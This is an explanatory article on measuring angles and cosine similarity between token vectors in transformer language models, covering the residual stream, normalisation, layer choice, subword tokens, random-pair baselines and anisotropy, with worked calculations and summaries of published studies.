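# Angles between token vectors in transformers: related meanings, parts of speech and attention

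## Token vectors, the residual stream and what an angle measures

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer, a type of neural network, as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Researchers measure how alike two vectors are by the angle between them, as if they were arrows drawn from the same point. A small angle between the vectors for *bread* and *toast* is evidence that the two words work similarly in the model, either because their meanings are close or because they have the same grammatical role. The strength of this evidence depends on where in the model the vectors come from and on what angle is typical between unrelated words.

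### One sentence through a model

A language model is given the words *She bought fresh* and has to predict the next word. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words like these are usually one token each, while a rarer word such as *sourdough* may be split into two or three. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

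The model has a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This row is the token's embedding vector. The lookup ignores context, so *fresh* has the same row in *fresh bread* as in *a fresh insult*. Each row has d entries, where d is the model's dimension (768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4096 in Meta's LLaMA-7B).

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes two ways that transformers represent word order. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector, specific to the token's position in the text, to the token's embedding vector. LLaMa brings in position later, inside attention. Two copies of the same word therefore have slightly different vectors before the first layer in GPT-2, but identical ones in LLaMa.

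From here on each position in the text carries a running total, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then works on one position at a time. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a plain sum, which in simpler notation is:

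new residual vector = old residual vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the final residual vector at *fresh* is the starting vector plus 24 additions, two per layer. Most of those additions depend in some way on *She bought*. Layers only add to the stream, but a layer can cancel something already there by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

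Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head scores pairs of tokens. At *fresh*, a head computes three scores, pairing *fresh* with *She*, with *bought* and with itself. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one, mixes information from the three positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at *fresh*. The head computes the scores using a matrix that the model learns in training, so two tokens with similar vectors will not necessarily score high.

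Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models normalise the residual vector before each attention and feed-forward step. This is the main reason to measure angles. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries from every entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. For example, the entries of (1, 2, 6) average 3, so subtraction leaves (−2, −1, 3), and dividing by the standard deviation of 2.16 gives about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The vector (10, 20, 60), which points the same way but is ten times as long, gives the same result. Before the learned rescaling, every output has length √d, so attention and the feed-forward network receive the residual vector's direction but almost no information about its length.

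Subtracting the average and applying the learned rescaling can each change the angle between two vectors, so an angle in the raw residual stream is not quite the angle between the inputs to the next step. Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction. Length still matters when vectors are added to the residual stream, because an addition of a given size turns a long residual vector less than it turns a short one.

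After the last layer, the model normalises once more and takes the dot product of the result at *fresh* with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

A token with a larger dot product is more probable as the next word, so the vector for *bread* should score high here and the vector for *although* low. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Some models use the same table for the embedding and unembedding vectors, which is called tied embeddings, and others train two separate tables.

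### Encoders and decoders

The model just described is a decoder, so the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. In an encoder, the vector at each position depends on the whole text. Elhage and colleagues note that the original transformer paired an encoder with a decoder for translation, and that many later language models dropped the encoder. GPT-2, GPT-J and LLaMA are decoders, while BERT and RoBERTa are encoders.

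In a decoder, the residual vector at *bank* is identical at every layer in *The bank was steep and muddy* and *The bank was closed on Monday*, so the angle between the two vectors is zero. Each vector depends only on the current and earlier tokens, and the sentences differ only after *bank*. In an encoder, which also uses later tokens, the two vectors can differ from the first layer on. When a decoder's vectors show no difference between two senses of a word, the words that distinguish those senses may come later in the text.

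The two families also differ in where they normalise, though this depends on a model's age as well as its type. According to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each addition to the stream, while GPT-J and the newer encoder ModernBERT normalise before each step. A vector taken between two layers of BERT has therefore already been normalised, unlike one from GPT-J.

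### From dot product to degrees

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both lengths:

cos θ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, illustrates this with hand-picked vectors for three phrases: (1, 0) for "cancer therapy", (0.8, 0.6) for "tumor treatment" and (0, 1) for "weather forecast". Stretching the second vector fivefold gives (4, 3), and the calculation is then as follows.

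- Dot product with (1, 0): 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4.
- Lengths: √(16 + 9) = 5, and 1.
- Cosine similarity: 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8.
- Angle: the angle whose cosine is 0.8, about 36.9 degrees.

The unstretched vector gives the same 0.8, and "weather forecast" has a cosine of 0 with "cancer therapy". Cosine similarity ignores length by design. Kulkarni warns that this loses information when length is meaningful, as it sometimes is in a transformer. The final comparison uses the dot product, so an unembedding vector with a cosine of 0.4 gets the same score as one half as long with a cosine of 0.8, and the token with the smallest angle to the final vector is not always the model's top prediction.

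Cosines and degrees do not run in step.

| Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.8° |
| 0.5 | 60.0° |
| 0.3 | 72.5° |
| 0.1 | 84.3° |
| 0 | 90.0° |

A drop in cosine from 1 to 0.9 covers almost 26 degrees, while a drop from 0.1 to 0 covers less than 6. Converting an average cosine to an angle therefore doesn't generally give the average angle. Two pairs with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average cosine of 0.5, which corresponds to 60 degrees, but their average angle is 55 degrees. Anyone comparing published figures needs to know whether each paper averaged cosines or angles.

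### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

In a space of 768 dimensions, an angle of 78 degrees between two vectors is much smaller than chance would predict, even though it is close to a right angle. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) shows why, step by step, in a few lines of algebra.

Two random directions can be represented as vectors of length 1. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until the first vector is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle is the dot product of the two vectors, which is now the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. For each entry, a value and its negative are equally likely, so the average is 0. The cosine between two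 random directions therefore has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

For d = 768 the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.036, or about 2 degrees either side of a right angle. For d = 4096 it is 0.016, or about 0.9 degrees. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) work out the whole distribution in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* and find that 99.7% of random pairs in 768 dimensions have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108, or an angle between roughly 84 and 96 degrees.

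Everyday intuition about angles fails in high dimensions because it comes from three dimensions, where two random vectors are equally likely to have any cosine from −1 to 1, and 40% of pairs have a cosine above 0.2. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) explain the high-dimensional case by treating the first vector as the north pole of a sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a second vector chosen at random will almost certainly be close to perpendicular to the first.

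A cosine of 0.2 is thus 5.5 standard deviations from zero when d is 768, and almost 13 when d is 4096. It is still an angle of 78 degrees. A paper that gives only one of these measures can make the result sound trivial or dramatic.

The argument is weaker, however, when the pair was found by searching for the largest cosine. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and if all the vectors were random, a couple of dozen of those pairs would have a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2 in 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore much stronger evidence that two tokens are related if the pair was chosen in advance than if it came from the top of a list of nearest neighbours.

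The calculation also assumes that vectors spread evenly over all directions, and in trained models they generally do not. Elhage and colleagues found that embedding and unembedding vectors mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. If 768-dimensional vectors varied evenly along only 100 directions, the standard deviation of their cosines would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable. Huang and colleagues treat the figure for random vectors as an idealised reference for the same reason and add a test based on their actual vectors. A model's baseline angle, the typical angle between unrelated words, has to be measured.

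### Why similar words should have similar vectors

*Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) argues that cosine similarity measures the share of features that two word vectors have in common. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of ten random vectors of length 1, one for each of its features, and two words share two features. The shared features contribute 2 to the dot product, and the other combinations contribute almost nothing because random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Each word's vector has a length of about √10, so the cosine is about 2/10, or 0.2. In this example, an angle of about 78 degrees means the words share a fifth of their features. A transformer's vectors are not such simple sums, but the example shows how two vectors can be separated by a large angle and still share features.

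The features are usually thought to reflect the contexts in which a word appears, so that words used in similar contexts receive similar vectors. Training to predict the next word gives a concrete reason to expect this. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which looks up a token's embedding vector and compares it directly with the unembedding vectors. The best such a model can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token. Nearly the same tokens follow *Tuesday* and *Thursday*, so the model should assign nearly the same next-token scores after either word. The simplest way to do that is to give the two words nearly the same embedding vector, which doesn't require anyone to label them as days of the week. In a full transformer, the layers do much of the prediction, and the direct path from embedding to unembedding handles the remaining patterns, such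 as *Obama* often following *Barack*.

In the distributional idea, a word's "context" includes grammar as much as topic. *Hot* and *cold* appear in much the same sentences despite their opposite meanings, and two otherwise unrelated verbs may both come before *the*. A small angle between two words is a sign of shared use, but further tests are needed to determine whether meaning, grammar or frequency explains it.

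## Choosing which vectors to compare

Measuring the angle between *bread* and *toast* requires choosing where in the model to take the vectors, what text to put around the words, how to treat a word that the tokeniser splits, and whether to measure before or after normalisation. Each choice can change the angle, and some also change what the angle is evidence of.

### Embedding, residual or unembedding vector

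Researchers can compare the embedding vectors of a whole vocabulary without running the model, but each token has a single embedding vector for all its senses. The residual vector at a given layer is specific to one occurrence of a word in a text, so it suits questions about senses or about the input to attention. The unembedding vector is used to score the word as a prediction, so two words with similar unembedding vectors get similar scores in most contexts.

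The angle between *a* and *an* can depend on whether we compare their embedding or unembedding vectors. The two words come after much the same words, which favours similar unembedding vectors, but different words follow them, which favours different embedding vectors. In a model with tied embeddings, one vector has to serve both purposes. Tying also affects the baseline angle.

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) deliberately contrasted two vectors for each word, both from Llama-3.1-8B: the embedding vector and the residual vector after layer 20 of 32. The researchers tried to recover these vectors from brain recordings of a person reading the word. Following the story can help a program learn to recover the layer-20 vectors, but not the embedding vectors. The researchers avoided the final layer because they presumed that it represents the expected next word more than a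 middle layer does.

### How a token's vector changes from layer to layer

Neighbouring layers usually give a token similar residual vectors, since each layer only adds to the vector it receives. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports high cosine similarity between adjacent layers of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but low similarity between the final layer and the early ones. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) found the same gradual change across layers in 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens.

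An older measurement on GPT-2 found a much more abrupt change. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, fed the model 512 random tokens and compared the vectors at every pair of layers. The starting vectors had a cosine close to 0 with those of every later layer. The vectors' average length grew 10.92-fold in the first layer, and by the last layer it was 109.8 times the original. Random tokens don't form sentences, so the figures may differ for real text.

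GPT-2 can keep a token's starting vector in full even when the cosine between it and a later layer's vector is near 0. Suppose the first layer adds a vector at right angles to the starting vector, and the sum is 10.92 times as long. The cosine between the starting vector and the sum is then 1/10.92, or 0.09, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. If the sum is 109.8 times as long, the cosine is 0.009. An angle between *bread* at one layer and *toast* at another would therefore mostly reflect the difference between the layers, so both vectors should come from the same layer.

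In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested how much of an early residual vector reflects the token itself and how much reflects context. For each of six models, they collected 2,000 contexts, 40 ending in each of 50 frequent tokens. They took each context's residual vector at the last token after the first layer and checked whether it was closer in angle to the same context's final-layer vector or to the final-layer vectors of the other 39 contexts ending in that token.

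In Qwen2.5-1.5B, when the 39 rivals ended in other tokens, about 2 of them (5.8%) were closer than the context's own final vector. When they ended in the same token, about 14 (36.4%) were closer. The figures for Gemma-7B were 5.9% and 25.3%. A good part of the early similarity therefore comes from the last token. But even among rivals with the same token, a context's own final vector was closer than the average rival in all six models. These contexts share an embedding vector at the last position, so the advantage must come from the text before it.

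The vectors for two occurrences of *bank* at an early layer tend to be close, even when the word means different things. Comparing them isolates the effect of context, while comparing *bank* with *shore* mixes the effects of context and token identity.

### Late layers and the next word

By the last layer of a decoder, the model uses the residual vector at *fresh* in *She bought fresh* to predict the next word, so the vector has to give *bread* a high score. Next-word training doesn't require it to stay similar to the vectors for *new* or *ripe*.

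In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) measured how the angle between residual vectors relates to next-word predictions at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and took the fourth token from the end of each. For every pair of passages, they calculated the angle between the residual vectors at a given layer and how much the model's next-word probabilities differed. The two measures were uncorrelated in early layers but had a clear positive correlation in roughly the last third of the layers, where smaller angles went with more similar predictions. When the words of the passages were shuffled, there was no consistent relation.

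Repeating the comparison on the full stop that ended every passage kept the token fixed, and the correlation was then positive and rose gradually with depth. Straight-line distance between vectors, which also depends on their lengths, had no such stable relation to predictions when the tokens differed.

Haim and McNamee also changed the vectors directly, because a correlation doesn't show that the model uses the angle. They gave the models 144 prompts of the form *Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is*. Shifting the vector at *May* towards the average vector for another month changed the answer mainly when done in the first two-thirds of the layers. Shifting the vector at the last token towards the average vector for another answer was effective mainly in the last third. In those layers, turning the vector without changing its length was enough to change the answer. Changing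 only its length had almost no effect at any layer.

The result for length is less surprising given that each later step normalises its input. Haim and McNamee suggest that length controls how sharply the probabilities peak, but their formula leaves out the final normalisation.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* places a related change in somewhat later layers. In eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, the last 21% of layers, on average, converted the representation of the predicted token into a form aligned with its unembedding vector. The number of layers involved was nearly constant, so they make up a smaller share of deeper models. Before these layers, comparing residual vectors directly with unembedding vectors revealed almost nothing about the prediction. However, a trained correction could already rank the eventual prediction first at about 20% of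 positions after the first layer. The information was in other directions, so the angle between a middle-layer residual vector and an unembedding vector can badly understate how related the two are.

Not all researchers avoid the last layer. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, partly because its vectors have passed through every other layer and so should, in theory, contain the richest context. The best evidence against using it comes from *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026), which tested how well 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, could be predicted from a weighted sum of the vector's entries at each layer of ten models. The final layer was never the best. The best layer was in the last fifth of the model under 1% of the time in decoders and about 7% of the time in encoders. These results may not carry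 over to angles, because a weighted sum can pick out information that barely affects the cosine. They are still a reason to avoid the layers where facts about the current word are hardest to recover.

### One sentence or many

Researchers have to choose what text, if any, to put around each word. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared using the word alone, the prompt *What is the meaning of the word [word]?*, and an average over 50 sentences from web pages. They scored each method by how much better it predicted the real ratings of each property than shuffled ones. Adding context improved the score for every property, and the 50-sentence average did best.

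A word given to the model by itself also sits at or near the start of the text, where vectors can be unusual. Song and Zhong left the first token out of their main measurements because it draws so much attention that it distorts the results. *OrthoRank* found that the vector of a token that draws this much attention hardly changes direction after the early layers, while the vectors of other tokens gradually turn towards it.

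Averaging over many sentences is not always the better choice, though. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested how well the cosines inside a model match its answers on two word-association tasks. They ran more than 17.5 million trials on eight instruction-tuned decoders, using 5,000 common English nouns.

- In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most related. Over 313 rounds, each noun met every other noun once.
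- In the free-association task, a model gave five associated words of its own, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun.

Each noun thus had a profile of responses. *Bread* and *toast* count as similar if they lead to the same words, such as *butter*. For 500,000 pairs of nouns, the researchers calculated the cosine between the two profiles and the cosine between the two residual vectors, then correlated the two sets of cosines.

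Averaged over models, layers and extraction methods, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. It was 0.20 with FastText, an older set of context-free word vectors, and 0.74 with the average similarities inside the other models. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation. On average, one of a noun's five nearest neighbours by residual vector was also among its five nearest by forced choice. So the angles only loosely reflect which words a model treats as related, and a noun's nearest neighbours are a poor guide to what the model would choose. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weak result for free association to sparse data, because two nouns seldom share many responses when the vocabulary is open.

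The layer of best match depended on the extraction method. The match with forced choice peaked at about 30% of the model's depth with a single prompt (either the question about meaning or the instructions from one of the tasks), and at about 72% with the average over 50 sentences. In a model with 32 layers, those depths are about layer 10 and layer 23. The average also gave a weaker match overall, 0.35 compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the prompts.

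Averaging was therefore better for predicting human ratings but worse for matching a model's choices. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that the 50 natural sentences mix senses and topics, which weakens the signal from the word being studied. The late peak is surprising because it falls where Haim and McNamee found that angles follow the next word. The 50 sentences may lead to different next words, whose effects partly cancel in the average and leave the noun's, but these experiments did not test this. Whatever the explanation, the layer where word meaning appears, such as layer 10, depends partly on the prompt.

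### Words in several pieces

The Llama-3.1 tokeniser splits *corkscrew* into *c*, *orks* and *crew*. In a decoder, only the last of these pieces can attend to all three, and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word emerges there after some layers. The embedding vector comes before those layers, so using the last piece's embedding gives *corkscrew* the vector of *crew*, as it does every other word that ends in that piece.

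Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, checked how well the last piece recovers the word. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, forced a split, and measured the cosine between the last piece and the intact word at the second-to-last layer. The results varied widely:

| Word | Split | Cosine with intact word |
|---|---|---|
| folder | fo + lder | 0.94 |
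| poor | po + or | 0.91 |
| food | fo + od | 0.51 |
| error | err + or | 0.48 |

The model's top next-word prediction also matched the one for the intact word more often when the cosine was higher. It matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest cosines and 24% in the lowest fifth. After *advance* + *d*, the model predicted *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. Across twelve models, those that apply position inside attention, such as LLaMA, took one to five layers to assemble the word, and those that add a learned position vector at the start, such as GPT-2, took five to ten. The test can't cover words that a tokeniser always splits, because they have no intact version to compare with, but these are the words for which a researcher has to choose a vector.

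The alternative is to average the vectors of the pieces, as Tikhomirova and Wulff, Schiekiera and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues do. This is reasonable in an encoder, but in a decoder the average includes the vector at *c*, which contains nothing about *orks* or *crew*. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested adding the vectors, which gives the same direction as averaging them. When the pieces went through the model together, their sum matched the original word's vector better than a sum of context-free vectors did. The quality of the match at each layer varied by model family, and Llama models did well in the middle layers. Where possible, the simplest solution is to compare only single-token words, though this leaves out rarer words.

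### Before or after normalisation

Mudarisov and colleagues took their vectors before the final normalisation, and Tikhomirova and Wulff took theirs after normalisation. Dividing vectors by their lengths does not change the angles between them, but the learned rescaling in normalisation can. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the rescaling doubles the first entry, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 3/5 and an angle of about 53 degrees.

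Vectors taken before normalisation describe the residual stream itself, while those taken after it describe the input to the next step, which matters for questions about attention. The choice also affects averages over sentences, because sentences that produce longer vectors count for more when the vectors are averaged before normalisation.

### The word *bank* through these choices

The word *bank* has the same embedding vector in *The flood washed away the river bank* and *She took her wages to the bank*, so the angle between the two occurrences is zero. The angle between *bank* and *river* is a single number that reflects every use of *bank* in training.

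At a middle layer of a decoder, the two residual vectors for *bank* can differ because *river* and *wages* come before it. In *The bank was steep and muddy*, the clue comes after *bank*, so the vector for *bank* can't reflect it. Feng and colleagues found that in a small Llama model, it was very hard to predict a property of a word from the vector of an earlier one. With BERT, an encoder, prediction worked well from any position. They also describe an earlier remedy of feeding the sentence in twice and taking the vectors from the second copy, where every word has the whole sentence before it.

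Near the last layer, the angle between the two vectors may shrink again. Both sentences could end at *bank*, so a full stop is a likely next token in each, and a small angle there may reflect only this shared prediction.

Averaging the vectors for *bank* over 50 sentences blends its senses in proportion to their frequency. Suppose 40 sentences are about money and 10 about rivers, and the two senses have perpendicular vectors of equal length. The average then lies 14 degrees from the money sense and 76 degrees from the river sense. To get a separate vector for each sense, a researcher has to sort the sentences by sense first. If the tokeniser splits *riverbank*, the last piece may be spelled *bank* but be a different token from the separate word, with its own embedding vector.

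### What to report

The same layer number can refer to different layers in different papers. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* numbers the embedding as layer 0, so its layer 1 would be the output of the first transformer layer. Busigin and Pinter number the first transformer layer as 0, so their layer 1 is the second. In GPT-2, one layer can turn a vector by nearly 90 degrees, so being off by one layer can spoil a replication.

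Schiekiera and colleagues set a good standard. They publish their prompts and state that they took the residual vector after the complete layer, used the last occurrence of the noun, averaged its pieces, subtracted the average vector of the vocabulary and left out the embedding layer. A description for a new measurement might read as follows:

- **Model:** Llama-3.1-8B, base version, with its standard tokeniser and start marker.
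- **Vector:** residual vector after layer 16 of 32, counting the embedding as layer 0, before normalisation.
- **Text:** 50 sentences per word from a named collection, published with the results, each with at least ten tokens before the word.
- **Word:** single-token nouns only, with a preceding space, at their last occurrence in the sentence.
- **Calculation:** average over sentences, then centring on the mean of all the nouns, then cosine for each pair. The published figure is the mean of the cosines, not of the angles.

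## Finding the angle between unrelated words

Random pairs of tokens from the embedding table of DistilBERT, a small encoder, have an average cosine of 0.53, or an angle of 58 degrees. In Llama 2 7B, a random pair is close to perpendicular. An angle of 58 degrees between *bread* and *toast* would therefore strongly suggest that the words are related in Llama 2, but in DistilBERT it would only match the average for random pairs. The baseline angle for unrelated words has to come from the same model and layer as the pair of interest.

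### Sampling random pairs

The measurement takes four steps:

1. Draw pairs of tokens at random from the same kind of text as the words of interest.
2. Take their vectors at one layer, calculate each pair's cosine and plot the results.
3. Record the mean and the standard deviation.
4. Repeat for the embedding table and every layer.

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, used 1,000 pairs per layer, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) used 10,000. A thousand pairs are enough to estimate the mean. If the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is off by about 0.003. The plot shows whether the average combines two separate groups, such as words and punctuation marks.

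Judging a single pair's cosine requires the standard deviation for random pairs as well as their mean. In GPT-2's embedding table, random pairs have a mean cosine of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054, so a pair with a cosine of 0.4 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. In BERT-base uncased, where the mean is 0.44, the same cosine is slightly below average.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) used this method to set a cutoff. The study looked for places where one layer of a Llama model adds a vector to the residual stream and the next layer partly cancels it, which gives a negative cosine between the two additions. Additions from adjacent layers at different tokens had a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff of −0.1 was about three standard deviations below the mean. The formula for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions gives a standard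 deviation of 0.016, which would have made the same cutoff seem about six standard deviations below the mean.

The random pairs should come from different texts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the last-token residual vectors of different prompts had an average cosine of about 0.2 at nearly every layer of Llama. Earlier work found that the cosine between tokens from the same prompt rises through Llama's layers, which is unsurprising because those tokens share a context.

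The cosine between unrelated words also depends on the language. Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages in nine open models and found higher cosines between random tokens in languages with less training data. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of data and the mean cosine was −0.95. So a baseline from English text would make unrelated words in Wolof or Twi look related.

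### Baselines in older and current models

Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, calculated the cosine between every pair of tokens in the embedding tables of 13 older models. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, gives mean cosines for six newer models. In the table, the rows down to GPT-2 are a selection of Luisto's results, and the other six are Shravan's. Each angle is the arccosine of the mean cosine.

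| Model | Mean cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (uncased) | 0.53 | 58° |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.32 | 71° |
| BERT-large (uncased) | 0.30 | 73° |
| T5-large | 0.12 | 83° |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.02 | 89° |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.27 | 74° |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 63° |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 83° |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 87° |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 87° |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 89° |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 89° |

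RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base are two sizes of the same design, but their baselines differ by 18 degrees, and neither could have been predicted from the other.

The baseline cosine is often far higher inside the model than in the embedding table. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 5,000 random pairs of residual vectors per layer in 21 decoders reading text in ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, the mean cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. It was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, which puts two unrelated tokens about 8 degrees apart. In the embedding table of the larger Qwen3-32B, unrelated tokens are almost perpendicular. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found mean cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in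 several Qwen models.

Other families differ. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports about 0.2 for Mistral as well as Llama, but about 0.8 for Pythia, a family of open research models. Feng and colleagues found that the cosine rises sharply at the second layer of their Llama models and then falls. In Gemma 3, according to Meyer and Buys, the cosine is high in most layers and drops steeply at the last. A chart that shows *bread* and *toast* moving apart at the last layer of Gemma 3 could therefore reflect only this general drop.

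### Two classes of embedding table

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) is the widest survey of current embedding tables. For each of 45 open models, Guha calculated the cosines between all pairs of tokens and set a threshold at their mean plus two standard deviations. Guha treats pairs above the threshold as possibly related and any similarity below it as accidental. In Llama 2 7B the threshold is a cosine of 0.0645, an angle of about 86 degrees.

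The models fall into two classes, 31 with a threshold below 0.1 and 14 with a threshold above 0.2. The highest threshold in the first class is 0.0996, in Llama 2 70B, and the lowest in the second is 0.202, in Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 7B is an extreme case at 0.999, which Guha does not explain.

Nearly all the models above the gap have tied embeddings. In models with separate tables, a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the two tables have different distributions of cosines. The distribution in tied tables resembles that of unembedding tables. Guha suggests that using one table for both purposes discourages the nearly perpendicular arrangement, but some tied models are below the gap and some untied ones are above it. The models above the gap also tend to have fewer dimensions, which complicates the comparison. Dimension alone doesn't explain the difference, since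 Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama 1.1B both have 2,048 dimensions but have thresholds of 0.28 and 0.06.

A high threshold can come from a high mean or a wide spread. Guha describes the class above the gap as having means far from zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. GPT-OSS-120B is in this class because its threshold is 0.23, but Shravan's mean for the model is only 0.05. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly five times the value for random vectors of that dimension. The model's unrelated tokens are therefore nearly perpendicular on average, but the angles between individual pairs vary widely.

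Guha calls the threshold a heuristic, and it is lenient. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of all pairs exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and therefore about 512 million pairs, so about 12 million would pass, far too many for a list of related pairs.

The same problem affects Guha's estimate of how many nearly perpendicular directions a model has room for. A standard formula for random vectors, with a constant fitted to simulations, allows only 277 directions in Llama 2 7B if every pair must stay within the threshold. Guha concludes that training packs vectors far more efficiently than chance and derives a new formula, which allows about 40 million. But the 32,000 trained vectors do not meet this condition, since millions of their pairs exceed the threshold. By this measure, they are less nearly perpendicular than 32,000 random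 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, among which fewer than 10,000 pairs would exceed it.

The pairs with the highest cosines are mostly spelling and inflection variants, such as *cat*, *Cat* and *cats*. Guha found that certain tokens act as hubs, which are often the nearest neighbour of ten or more variants. Pairs related only in meaning, such as *cat* and *dog*, have lower cosines. Shravan similarly found that the five nearest neighbours of *run* in DeepSeek-V3 are all *run* itself with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, not *running*, *runner* or *ran*.

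Guha also tried the best-known test of word vectors, which adds *woman* to *king*, subtracts *man* and looks for *queen* nearby. After Guha removed tokens that contain *king*, *woman* or *women*, the 40 nearest tokens included *queen* and *girl*, but *queen* was not first. Guha takes this as evidence that directions carry meaning. This is weak evidence, because the sum contains the vectors for *king* and *woman*, and their ordinary neighbours would rank high even if subtracting *man* did nothing useful.

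### How a shared vector hides a relationship

Researchers call the uneven spread of vectors over directions anisotropy. Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that it affects BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, across their layers, and described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. Later work corrected this picture for embedding tables. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that embedding vectors spread almost evenly around their own average, but that this average has moved away from zero, so the vectors as a group lie in one direction from zero.

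A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each word has a vector of length 1 of its own, and the vectors of unrelated words are perpendicular. Training then adds the same vector *u*, also of length 1 and perpendicular to all of them, to every word. For unrelated words *a* and *b*:

- Dot product: (a + u) · (b + u) = a · b + u · u = 0 + 1 = 1.
- Length of each sum: √(1 + 1) = √2.
- Cosine: 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

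If the words' own vectors have a cosine of 0.3, the dot product is 1.3 and the cosine is 0.65, or about 49 degrees. Subtracting the average of all the vectors, called centring, removes *u* and restores the cosines of 0 and 0.3, because the words' own vectors average to almost zero over a large vocabulary.

If the token vectors all share an added vector of length s, a true cosine of c becomes (c + s²) / (1 + s²), so the difference between related and unrelated words shrinks quickly as s grows.

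| Length of shared vector | Unrelated pair | Related pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.993 |

The last row gives the baseline that Holmström and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B. Unrelated words in this model have a cosine of 0.99, and the related pair differs only in the third decimal place, so a cosine of 0.99 does not show that two words are related.

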